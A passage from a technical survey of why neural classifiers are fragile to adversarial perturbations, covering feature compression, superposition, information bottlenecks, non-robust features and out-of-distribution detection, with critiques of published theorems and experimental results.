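These results are weaker evidence for misalignment than they may seem. The changes in g along the line add up to the total difference in g between the two photographs, so the prediction is this difference divided by the size of the gradient at the spaniel. That ratio estimates the attack size for any function that is nearly straight over such a short distance. The cosines themselves were mostly below 0.01, far smaller than the attack shares, so the gradient cannot have had a similar size along the whole line.

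The comparison with an optimal classifier is also uncertain. The nearest photograph of an Afghan hound in a collection usually differs from the spaniel photograph in background, pose and lighting as well as breed. An edited version of the spaniel photograph that changed only the dog could be much closer, and the optimal tolerance would then be less than half the distance to the nearest photograph in the collection.

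In 2026 the group published this work as a conference paper, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, and as a student abstract, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. The abstract's "may be" fits the evidence better than the paper's "is". The theorems establish that misalignment can cause fragility, and the experiments on small networks show it doing so, but the tests on photographs do not rule out other causes.

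### Features that share directions

A network may also have to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. This effect is called interference. Ordinary inputs activate only a few features at a time, which keeps interference low, but an adversary can activate combinations that ordinary inputs never contain.

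Suppose an input gives the amount of evidence for each of four classes, and the true class is the one with the most. A network has to store the four amounts in two dimensions, so it represents the classes by the directions up, right, down and left. Evidence for "down" then counts against "up". If the input has 1 unit of evidence for "up" and 0.8 for "right", the network correctly answers "up". An adversary who adds 0.3 for "down" reduces the score for "up" to 0.7, and the network now answers "right", although "up" still has the most evidence.

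Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task of this kind because the true class after an attack is known exactly. They derived the best ℓ₂ attack for a linear network that encodes the input with the matrix W_e and scores class c with the vector w_c. To move the prediction from class j to class k, the adversary should change the input in the direction

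W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

In the four-class example, an attack that changes the classification from "up" to "right" should lower the evidence for "up" and "left" and raise it for "right" and "down", all by equal amounts. Half of these changes, those for "left" and "down", affect classes that seem unrelated to the decision.

A standard gradient-based attack found nearly the same directions as the formula, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the network's size. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. Any change that altered its prediction also altered the true class.

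But having fewer dimensions than classes does not always cause this problem. Three classes can share two dimensions without it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each class's score is then 1.5 times its own evidence minus half the total evidence. Because the total is the same for all three, the class with the most evidence always has the highest score. As with the two codewords, the outcome depends on how the directions are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that the geometry of the features determines which directions interfere, "not the compression ratio alone".

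The geometry may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated in the training data, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The networks arranged the classes almost identically when correlations in the data fixed the order of the classes, and 98% of attacks then transferred.

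Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers, image classifiers that use attention. They measured how much each attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the interference between the class vectors predicted these changes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. A network with a low correlation can still be easy to fool, because the correlation describes only the form of the attacks. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89% to 59%.

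A similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the networks mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and expect it to matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

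*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) connects the same mechanism to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals from few measurements. In compressed sensing, recovery succeeds with high probability when conditions are random. A network can learn to suppress the small amount of interference that usually occurs, but an adversary can create more interference than the network has learned to suppress.

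### Compressible weights

Compression can also refer to a network's weights. Engineers often shrink a trained network by removing weak neurons or replacing a weight matrix with a simpler one. This works best if a few neurons or singular values account for most of the matrix's effect.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that compressible weights create a few very sensitive directions. For example, a matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has the same sum of squared weights as a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 0. But an input change of length 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1 with the first matrix and by as much as 1 with the second.

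Their theorem limits the largest singular value of a matrix with h rows and columns:

σ₁ ≤ [(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] × (√h/k) × ‖W‖_F.

Here ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the k largest singular values make up a share 1 − ε of the total. The smallest of these k values is 1 − β times the largest. For the first matrix, k is 100 and the bound is exactly 1. For the second, k is 1 and the bound is 100, although the true value is 10.

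The argument depends mainly on the experiments, because an upper limit on sensitivity can rise without the sensitivity itself rising. Barsbey and colleagues trained a small MNIST network to concentrate its weights in a few singular values while holding their overall size constant. Accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the attacks increasingly followed the dominant directions. Larger networks, including vision transformers, also became less robust as their weights became more compressible, and adversarial training did not remove the effect.

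More compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, where a single perturbation fools the network on many inputs. Increasing only the overall size of the weights made ordinary attacks more effective, but not universal ones. This supports the explanation that compressible weights make the network sensitive to the same directions across many inputs.

Barsbey and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which sparse or compressible networks were more robust, and one that found moderate sparsity helpful and extreme sparsity harmful. In the two-codeword example, a matrix that keeps only the projection onto the difference between the codewords has a single nonzero singular value, so it is as compressible as possible. Yet a classifier that uses it is as robust to ℓ₂ attacks as any other. Its sensitive direction is the one in which the classes differ most,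 so an adversary can do no better against it than against the optimal classifier.

### Checking an answer against the input

If an attack succeeds because the features leave out most of the input, the full input should often contradict the wrong label. The Iowa group's consistency check, described earlier, looks for such contradictions. The linear theorem guarantees that the check detects attacks of length up to D − r if it can compare the input with every codeword for the predicted label.

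Xie and colleagues tested the idea on DeepSpeech, a speech recognition system, with ten sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities*. A text-to-speech program read the sentences aloud, and a microphone recorded them. The researchers then added a signal to the recordings that made DeepSpeech transcribe nearly every one as "he travels the fastest who travels alone", with a few spelling mistakes. The added signal had about 1/3,000 of the power of the speech.

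To check a transcript, the group had the same program read part of it aloud and compared the result with the recording. All ten attacked recordings failed the check because their correlation with the new audio was close to zero. Some unattacked recordings also failed because DeepSpeech had mistranscribed them. The test was easier than it would be with human speakers, because the same artificial voice produced both the original audio and the reconstruction.

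For MNIST, Yi and colleagues tried two versions. The simpler one uses a separate network for each digit to predict a small hidden part of the picture from the rest, and a large error suggests that the predicted label is wrong. The other uses a generator for each digit and searches its possible outputs for the picture closest to the input. The table gives the range of results across digits.

| Check | Attacked pictures detected | Ordinary pictures accepted |
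|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden pixels, four digits | 76% to 96% | 79% to 99% |
| Searching with a generator, ten digits | 97% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

The generator results come from 90 attacked and 90 ordinary pictures per digit. They also required restricting the search, because a generator with too much freedom can reproduce other digits. The generator for 9 reproduced an attacked 0 with an error of 0.53 without the restriction and 0.98 with it.

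All these attacks targeted only the classifier. An adversary who knows about the check can search for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. Neither of the 2019 papers tests such an attack, although Yi and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner on bypassing ten earlier detection methods. Gao and colleagues later quoted the claim that defences based on other explanations "all end up broken without exception", citing, among others, work by Bryniarski and colleagues on evading detectors.

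The guarantee requires a generator that covers every legitimate input for a label and none for other labels. With one such generator for each class, we could classify an input by finding the generator that comes closest to it. A perfect check is therefore at least as hard to build as a perfect classifier for the codeword model, and practical checks depend on how well the generators model each class.

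## The opposite claim, that surplus features cause the fragility

The Iowa group attributes adversarial fragility to evidence that a classifier leaves out. The opposite explanation, based on the theory of sufficient statistics, is that the fragility comes from surplus features the classifier keeps.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, illustrate this with a small network that decides whether two binary inputs are equal. They added an irrelevant third input and connected it to the network through two weights, each of which could be −1, 0 or 1. With both weights at 0, the network was right for all eight input combinations. With each of the other eight settings, it was wrong for four or six.

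### A theorem about redundancy

Wang and colleagues define the redundancy of features T(X) as

H(T(X)) − H(T_min(X)),

where T_min is a minimal sufficient statistic for the label. Their theorem states that if T is sufficient and a classifier based on it has adversarial examples, then T is not minimal. If this were true, minimal sufficient features would make a classifier immune.

The proof constructs a second statistic, T′, which equals T on benign inputs but gives each adversarial input the features of some benign input. Suppose this merges two feature values, one with probability p from benign inputs and the other with probability w from adversarial ones. The entropy falls by

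p log₂(1/p) + w log₂(1/w) − (p+w) log₂(1/(p+w)).

This is positive whenever p and w are both positive. If T′ is also sufficient, T is not minimal, because T′ has lower entropy.

The published proof uses a faulty argument for the entropy step. It splits the fall in entropy into two terms and rules out negative values for either on the false assumption that x log x always increases with x. The function decreases until x reaches about 0.37. With p = w = 0.1, the two terms are 0.332 and −0.132 bits. Their sum is still positive, at 0.2 bits, so this error is easy to repair.

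A more serious problem is that the proof assumes T′ is sufficient without checking it. The paper defines an adversarial example as a nearby input with a different prediction, but doesn't require the true label to stay the same. A counterexample uses the three sensors that are each wrong 10% of the time, and a classifier that counts the readings equal to 1 and follows the majority. Changing 1, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 0 changes the prediction, so it meets the definition. But the count is a minimal sufficient statistic. The coin shows 1 with probability 90% given the first input and 10% given the second, so merging the two would lose information, and the theorem as published is false.

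A narrower version of the claim is true. If two inputs both occur with positive probability and have the same label probabilities, but the classifier gives them different predictions, then its features are not minimal. The features must distinguish the two inputs, whereas a minimal sufficient statistic would merge them. This follows from the definition of minimality, whatever the distance between the inputs.

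The proof depends on the condition of positive probability. If w is zero, merging does not lower the entropy, and the strict inequality fails. For example, the classifier that uses only the first of three perfect sensors has a minimal and sufficient feature, but inputs such as 0, 1, 1, which never occur in training, can still fool it.

If such inputs occur, even very rarely, the formal result changes. Suppose that in one case in a million, a randomly chosen sensor reports the wrong value. The majority vote is then a minimal sufficient statistic, and the first reading is no longer sufficient. But the first reading loses only about 0.000008 bits, so training on ordinary data barely favors the majority vote. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs common enough for the difference to matter.

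One of Wang and colleagues' experiments fits this account. They trained networks on different proportions of attacked pictures, then estimated the entropy of the last layer's features on attacked pictures that still fooled the networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more robust networks' features had lower entropy. This supports a link between robustness and compact features, although adding attacked pictures also changed what the networks needed to learn.

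They also found that attacked pictures themselves have higher entropy. A lossy compression program reduced ordinary MNIST pictures to 431 bytes on average and pictures attacked with the fast gradient sign method to 504. This is weaker evidence, since almost any noise makes a mostly black picture harder to compress. For CIFAR-10 pictures altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest effective change, the difference was only 0.2 bytes out of 741. Wang and colleagues recommend compressing inputs as far as accuracy allows. This is risky, because compression can remove details that matter to people. The classifier that rounds MNIST pixels to black or white, for example, also erases faint strokes that change which digit a person sees.

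### Features that ignore nuisances

Achille and Soatto's bound on nuisance information is another argument for minimal features. When the input determines the label, minimal sufficient features carry no information about any nuisance, such as lighting, so an adversary who changes only the lighting should be unable to affect them.

Zero mutual information with the nuisance is not quite enough to establish this. Like the majority vote, the reading of a single sensor that is wrong 10% of the time carries no information about errors, yet an error always changes the reading. The relevant quantity is I(Z;N|Y), the information Z carries about the nuisance once the label is known, which is 0.469 bits for this sensor.

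A similar derivation limits this quantity too. The label and the nuisance affect the features only through the input, so

I(Z;Y) + I(Z;N|Y) = I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X),

and therefore

I(Z;N|Y) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y).

If the features contain nothing about the input beyond the label information, the right-hand side is zero. For a given label, the features then have the same distribution whatever the nuisance is.

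This protects only against changes that count as nuisances in the training distribution, which excludes typical backgrounds and anything else correlated with the label. With perfect sensors, the pattern of errors never varies, so no features can carry information about it, and even a classifier that relies on the first reading satisfies the bound. An adversary who flips that reading introduces an error, which never happened in training. Similarly, features that ignore every kind of lighting in a collection of photographs may still respond to a pattern of pixel changes that no camera produces.

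### Training with a bottleneck

If surplus information causes the fragility, training a network to discard it should help. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made this possible for large networks. Their network does not compute a fixed set of features for each picture. It computes a mean and a standard deviation for each feature and then draws the features at random. Training minimises

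average of log(1/q(Y|Z)) + λ × average of KL(p(z|x), r(z)),

where the first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the feature distribution for one picture and a fixed normal distribution, r(z). Its average is an upper bound on I(X;Z), so a larger λ forces the network to keep less information about the picture. (The paper calls this weight β, but in Tishby and colleagues' formula a larger β has the opposite effect.) The random draws also hide small differences between pictures, which should make it harder for a small perturbation to get through.

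On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0%, while bottleneck networks kept significantly more accuracy over a broad range of λ. But they were also surprisingly robust when λ was close to zero. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical form of their classifier, so compression did not produce the whole gain.

For ImageNet, they attached a bottleneck to the second-to-last layer of a trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The best version was 80.12% accurate while keeping only about 45 bits per picture. With λ at zero, the network kept over 10,000 bits and was 78.87% accurate. They then tried to make the networks classify 30 photographs as soccer balls. The attack succeeded on all 30 without a bottleneck but on only 17 with one, and the average ℓ₂ change was 43.3, compared with 6.5 for a comparable network. However, the other 13 photographs were also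 misclassified, though not as soccer balls, so all 30 attacks succeeded as untargeted attacks.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed that several failures of neural networks, including adversarial vulnerability, come partly from "retaining too much information about the training data". In the ideal case, the features satisfy

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y),

so they contain all the label information and nothing else. To approach it, he trains networks to minimise

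I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Y;Z).

The first term is the surplus, the information Z contains about the picture beyond what the label gives. It is an upper limit on the nuisance information I(Z;N|Y). Fischer treats the connection with adversarial attacks as a hypothesis to test, since the theory does not establish it.

On Fashion-MNIST, more compressed networks were more robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded against the undefended network but only 35.8% of the time against the network with γ = 1. That network retained only 2.3 nats of information about the picture, just enough to identify one of ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the best network with γ = 1 reached 97.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures. It also did better under attack than an adversarially trained network at all the perturbation limits tested except ℓ∞ limits between 2/255 and 7/255.

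Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 25 levels of compression. Under the ℓ∞ attack, many of the compressed networks outperformed the network adversarially trained against it. But the result depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales values inside the network. With batch normalisation, similar networks rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the attack. Some of the most compressed networks never learned to classify.

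### Stronger attacks

Most of the CIFAR-10 tests used projected gradient descent, or PGD. This attack takes a series of small steps that increase the network's loss, and moves the picture back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. If the loss hardly changes around a picture, the attack gets little guidance and can miss adversarial examples close by, a problem called gradient obfuscation or gradient masking. Fischer argued that his networks did not have this problem, because attacks designed for other networks were even less effective against them. But those attacks can fail for other reasons, such as differences between the networks.

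Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, found clear signs of gradient obfuscation. They trained bottleneck networks on MNIST and attacked them with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, which lets an adversary turn every picture the same shade of grey, so no classifier can beat the 10% accuracy of guessing. The networks scored higher than that under the one-step fast gradient sign method, so the attack had missed effective changes. With a limit of 0.2, restarting PGD from enough random points reduced their accuracy to zero. With a limit of 0.1, repeated restarts could reduce their accuracy below that of an undefended network.

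On CIFAR-10, even some undefended networks scored higher under PGD than the 45.8% reported for a well-known adversarially trained network. Korshunova and colleagues then combined AutoAttack with the MultiTargeted attacks, using up to 200 steps and ten restarts. Every undefended network fell to 0%. The accuracy of the conditional bottleneck networks varied widely between training runs, and the best reached 15.8%. The loss was almost flat around that network's test images, which explains why the weaker attacks had been less effective.

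This re-evaluation used smaller networks than Fischer's, so it does not measure how robust his were, but it does show that his kind of test can greatly overstate the robustness a bottleneck provides. Some bottleneck networks were still more robust than the undefended ones, but Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether the method helps. Even the best result was far below the roughly 75% accuracy that the leading adversarially trained networks now reach under AutoAttack with the same perturbation limit.

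They also tested whether bottleneck training finds minimal features when these are easy to describe. Each input consisted of two numbers. The sign of the first always gave the label, and its size ranged up to 10. The sign of the second matched the label 90% of the time, and its size was at most 1. The ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first number, but the trained network also used the second. Shifting the second number by 1 was enough to fool it. A failed bottleneck defence is therefore not strong evidence against minimal features, because the network may not have learned them.

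Research on such defences has continued. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, propose a more accurate bound for training and report significantly better robustness. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) finds that wrong training labels can undermine a bottleneck, and reports that a modified version outperforms its baselines under label noise and adversarial attacks. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the strongest baseline defence, and uses a bottleneck to study the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

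The standard compression measure may also be a poor guide to robustness. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) trained MNIST networks under fast-gradient-sign attacks of different strengths. Attacks with a limit of 1.0 severely disrupted learning and attacks with a limit of 0.01 did not, but the standard measure was nearly the same in both cases. A measure that accounts for synergy between features distinguished the two cases.

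### Penalising sensitivity

A bottleneck counts bits, whereas an adversary is limited by distance. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, therefore add a penalty on how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input. They measure this with the Fisher information,

Φ(Z|X) = average of ‖∇ₓ log p(Z|X)‖²,

where p(z|x) is the probability density of the features z for the input x, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives its rate of change in each direction of the input. In one version of their method, the features minimise

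−I(Z;Y) + λ Φ(Z|X).

If the features are a matrix A times the input plus standard normal noise, Φ is the sum of the squared entries of A. In the example with two codewords, a projection in a random direction typically kept only about 1/28 of the distance between them. The random projection therefore needs weights 28 times as large to distinguish the codewords through the same noise as well as the aligned projection does. With those weights, both features carry the same number of bits about the input and the label, so a plain bottleneck scores them equally. But the Fisher information Φ of the random projection is 784 times as large, so the new penalty strongly favours the direction in which the classes differ most.

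The penalty also obeys its own data-processing inequality. Pensia and colleagues prove that for a prediction computed from the features,

Φ(Ŷ|X) ≤ Φ(Z|X),

so later stages cannot increase this kind of sensitivity. Another lemma shows that an upper limit on Φ also limits I(X;Z). Robust features in this sense are therefore compressed to some degree, but the random projection shows that compressed features need not be robust.

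When an input changes by a small length ε, the divergence between the old and new feature distributions is at most about ε²Φ/2, with Φ evaluated at the original input. The published lemma states this as an equality, but in the matrix example the divergence depends on the direction of the change and is usually smaller. The result still supports the penalty as an upper bound.

However, the bound applies only to very small changes. Suppose the feature is a yes-or-no answer whose probability follows a logistic curve with weights w. At each input,

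Φ = ‖w‖² × P(yes) × P(no).

For an input at a distance of 0.1 from the decision boundary, this penalty is 0.25 when ‖w‖ is 1 but only about 0.00008 when ‖w‖ is 200. It is lower in the second case because the predicted probability is very close to 0 or 1, but an adversary still has to move the input the same distance to change the answer. A low Fisher information can therefore reflect the same flatness that caused attacks on bottleneck networks to miss adversarial inputs. Pensia and colleagues report that their method increased robustness on artificial and real data.

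### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) instead attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that small changes to the input can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but nothing in training a network only for accuracy prevents it from using them.

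Their main experiment used relabelled pictures. The researchers used an attack to alter a picture of a dog, for example, until a trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on many such pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with their normal labels. As *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains, in one version of the training set they chose each new label at random, so only the non-robust features could predict it. In the other version, the new label depended on the original class, so the visible animal also predicted the label, but that label named a different animal. Networks trained on either set still learned to classify ordinary pictures.

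The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats. This challenges the idea that adversarial examples exploit irrelevant information. A minimal sufficient statistic can discard a non-robust feature only if the other features already contain the same label information.

A small problem from Tsipras and colleagues illustrates the conflict. The label is 1 or −1. One number equals the label 95% of the time. Another 100 numbers are each centred on 0.3 times the label, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Predicting the label from the sign of those 100 numbers' sum gives an error of only 0.13%. But an adversary who can shift each number by 0.6 can move all 100 from one class's centre to the other's, which raises the error to 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the first number still has an error of 5%. Discarding the 100 weaker numbers therefore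 protects the classifier, even though they contain useful evidence. Korshunova and colleagues found that a bottleneck network was more robust than a plain linear one on this problem, but only when it drew its features at random during the test.

Gao and colleagues reply that non-robust features "may just be a compressed part of robust features", and blame the classifier for using only that part. In their construction, the network relies on a small component of a much longer vector that an optimal classifier can use. They conclude that researchers should not remove such features from the data. With the three perfect sensors, for instance, each reading is fragile by itself, but removing all the fragile readings would leave none to vote on.

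Later experiments support parts of both accounts. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set intended to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced networks with considerable robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested robust features with self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from pictures without labels. The resulting networks were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, so the choice of training data does not guarantee robustness. Non-robust features were also much less useful there than in ordinary training with labels, so Li and colleagues regard them as shortcuts that suit one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some attacks don't use non-robust features directly, and calls the resulting inputs "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular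 set of weights.

### Which inputs count, and which changes

Part of the disagreement disappears if both sides judge minimality on the same inputs. Suppose the adversary flips one of the three perfect sensors or none, and each of these four outcomes has probability 1/4.

| Features | Bits about the input, in training | Bits about the coin, in training | Bits about the input, under attack | Bits about the coin, under attack |
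|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.189 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three readings | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In training, all three choices, including the full set of readings, are minimal sufficient statistics because only two inputs occur. Under attack, the first reading loses most of the label information, as the Iowa group would predict. The full set has 2 bits of surplus, which a badly chosen last step could use, as Wang and colleagues would predict. Only the majority vote remains minimal and sufficient, and none of these attacks changes its answer. The corrected version of Wang and colleagues' theorem now applies because the attacked inputs have positive probability.

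To use this, the designer must know which attacks to include. If the adversary can flip two sensors, the majority vote fails. If the designer includes changes that alter the true label but keeps the original label, the classifier learns to ignore evidence that matters, as in the MNIST networks trained against large changes.

The two sides also disagree because they measure changes differently. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, an adversary who could shift every number by 0.6 made the 100 weak numbers useless. If the adversary instead has an ℓ₂ limit of 0.6, it has to divide that change among all the numbers. The classifier that adds up the 100 numbers then has an error of at most 0.8%, compared with 5% for the classifier that uses only the first number. Discarding the weak numbers is therefore better against the first adversary but worse against the second, even though the features and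 the information they carry in training are the same in both cases.

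## Inputs from outside the training categories

Even without an adversary, a classifier can fail because it has discarded evidence it needs. If a network trained on lions and garbage trucks receives a picture of an airplane, neither label is right, and the network should report that the picture is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs whose true label is not among the training categories. The network may be unable to do this because training gave it no reason to learn the features that would identify an airplane.

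### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A detector computes a score from a network's features or outputs and compares it with a threshold. Four scores are common:

- The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely category. A low value suggests a novel input.
- The energy score is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. A high value suggests a novel input.
- The Mahalanobis distance runs from the features z to the nearest class centre μ and allows for how much the features vary in each direction. Its square is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where Σ is the features' covariance matrix.
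- The nearest-neighbour distance runs from the features to those of the k-th closest training example.

Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's success. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random novel input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate is usually the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Some papers swap the two groups, but in both versions guessing gives 95% and lower is better.

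Let V record whether an input is novel. The score depends on the input only through the features, so by the data-processing inequality

I(V;score) ≤ I(V;Z).

If novel and familiar inputs have the same distribution of features, no score computed from those features can separate them.

### The label-blindness theorem

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) describes conditions under which this must happen. The networks learn without category labels, from a substitute task such as predicting how far a picture is rotated. The input has two independent parts, X₁ and X₂. The answer to the substitute task, Y₁, depends only on X₁, and the category, Y₂, depends only on X₂. Among all features sufficient for Y₁, training finds those that minimise the bottleneck loss I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y₁). The theorem states that these features carry no information about X₂ or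 the category.

A short proof has three steps:

1. Among sufficient features, those with the lowest bottleneck loss are minimal. Because the input determines Y₁, they are a relabelled copy of Y₁.
2. The features therefore depend on the input only through X₁. By the data-processing inequality, I(X₂;Z) ≤ I(X₂;X₁) = 0.
3. The category is a function of X₂, so the same inequality gives I(Y₂;Z) = 0.

Yang and colleagues use a longer argument for the second step. They sort the possible features into those that depend on X₁ alone, on X₂ alone or on both, and rule out the last two groups. They also prove that the choice of training categories makes no difference, because selecting pictures by category restricts X₂ but leaves the distribution of X₁ unchanged and the two parts independent.

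The theorem also follows from Achille and Soatto's limit on nuisance information, because X₂ is a nuisance for the substitute task and minimal features contain no information about the input beyond Y₁. Features with a surplus of s bits may carry up to s bits about X₂. Recording whether an input is novel takes at most one bit, so a surplus of one bit is enough to remove the guarantee. The trained networks described earlier often had a much larger surplus.

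### Red and green digits

Suppose the training pictures show the digits 0 and 1, each red half the time and green half the time. A network learns features for naming the colour, and the minimal features are one bit, "red" or "green". A red 7 then has the same features as a red 0, and if 7s are also red half the time, every detector that uses these features has an AUROC of 50%. The detector might flag a blue 7 as unusual, but it would then flag a blue 0 too.

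Fano's inequality extends the result to features that carry a little information about novelty, a case that Yang and colleagues call approximate label blindness. Suppose that 60% of the 7s are red and that the test contains equal numbers of novel and familiar digits. The colour then carries 0.0073 bits about novelty, and by Fano's inequality any detector that relies on it must be wrong about 45% of the time. The best such detector labels every red digit as novel, with an error of 45% and an AUROC of 55%.

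However, the published result has a gap, because minimality concerns only inputs that occur in training. Features could output "red" or "green" for 0s and 1s and "other" for any other shape. These features are just as minimal as ones that output only the color, since "other" never occurs in training, but they detect every 7. The guarantee therefore needs the further assumption that the network ignores shape in novel pictures too. This is plausible if using shape never helped the network in training, but it doesn't follow from minimality.

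Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, ran a similar experiment with a network that did learn the digits. The network was trained on coloured 0s and 1s whose colour was correlated with the digit, and tested on other digits in the same colours. The maximum softmax probability misclassified 43.0% of the novel digits as familiar, compared with 4.3% for a score based on correlations between features. The network had kept most of the evidence of novelty, which the softmax score did not use.

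### Holding out categories from the same collection

Many tests of detectors take familiar and novel pictures from different collections, which also differ in style and subject. A detector can then succeed without any information about the categories. *LoD* (2025) makes the same criticism and builds harder tests by taking both kinds of picture from one collection.

Yang and colleagues call their version adjacent out-of-distribution detection. They train on a random three quarters of the categories in a collection and use the rest as novel inputs, repeating the experiment three times. Their main collections contain seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The baseline is a ResNet-50 trained with category labels. SimCLR and rotation prediction train the same kind of network without those labels, and SimCLR does so by training it to match two altered copies of the same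 picture. The diffusion method hides parts of a picture, fills them in and measures how far the result differs from the original. CLIPN uses a network already trained on captioned pictures. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method and score | Facial expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels, softmax probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
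| Rotation, nearest-neighbour distance | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

Most results without labels are close to chance. The SimCLR network trained on cars reaches a much higher AUROC, 98.1% using nearest-neighbour distances, when the novel pictures come from CIFAR-10. A test with such different pictures would not have revealed the problem. Results improve with labels, but the baseline's false-positive rates are still between 81% and 89%.

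The rotation results fit the theorem best. The angle is chosen at random, so it is independent of the category, and the scores are near 50%. But when Yang and colleagues held out categories from CIFAR-10, rotation reached 71.4%, probably because recognising an upright horse or truck takes features that also help to tell them apart. The theorem's assumption of independence fits SimCLR less well, because SimCLR's task is to identify a picture, and the picture determines the facial expression. The network can still identify the picture by recognising the face and ignoring the expression, which would explain the low score without the theorem.

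### Training pictures from one domain

A network trained on category labels may still discard the information needed to recognize a novel input. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) study classifiers whose training pictures all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Knowing that a picture is a tissue slide does not help identify the type of tissue, so training does not reward features that distinguish slides from other pictures. They adapt the label-blindness proof to this case, with the domain features X_d in the role of X₂, and conclude that training on one domain "inevitably" leads to I(X_d;Z) = 0.

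This theorem has the same limitation. If a domain feature never varies in training, its mutual information with any other variable is zero, even if that variable is a complete copy of the picture. A value of zero therefore does not show that the network has discarded the feature, or how the network will respond to a chest X-ray.

The experiments tested networks trained on 11 single-domain image collections. The test inputs were held-out categories from the same collection and pictures from other domains, including handwritten digits, street numbers and chest X-rays. The table gives false-positive rates for a ResNet-50, averaged over ten of the collections, and for DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a wide variety of pictures.

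| Detector | New category, same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, nearest-neighbour distance | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| DINOv2 without further training, nearest-neighbour distance | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then ResNet-50 with nearest-neighbour distance | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The filter in the last row rejects pictures that are far from the training pictures in DINOv2's features, with a threshold that keeps 99% of the training pictures. The ResNet-50 then checks the rest. This almost removes the weakness on new domains and leaves performance on new categories unchanged. The average omits a collection of rock photographs, where the filter worked badly because unusual training pictures, such as one of a marble countertop, made the threshold too loose. The false-positive rate on new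 domains for that collection was 52.5%, falling to 27.9% when the threshold kept 98% of the training pictures.

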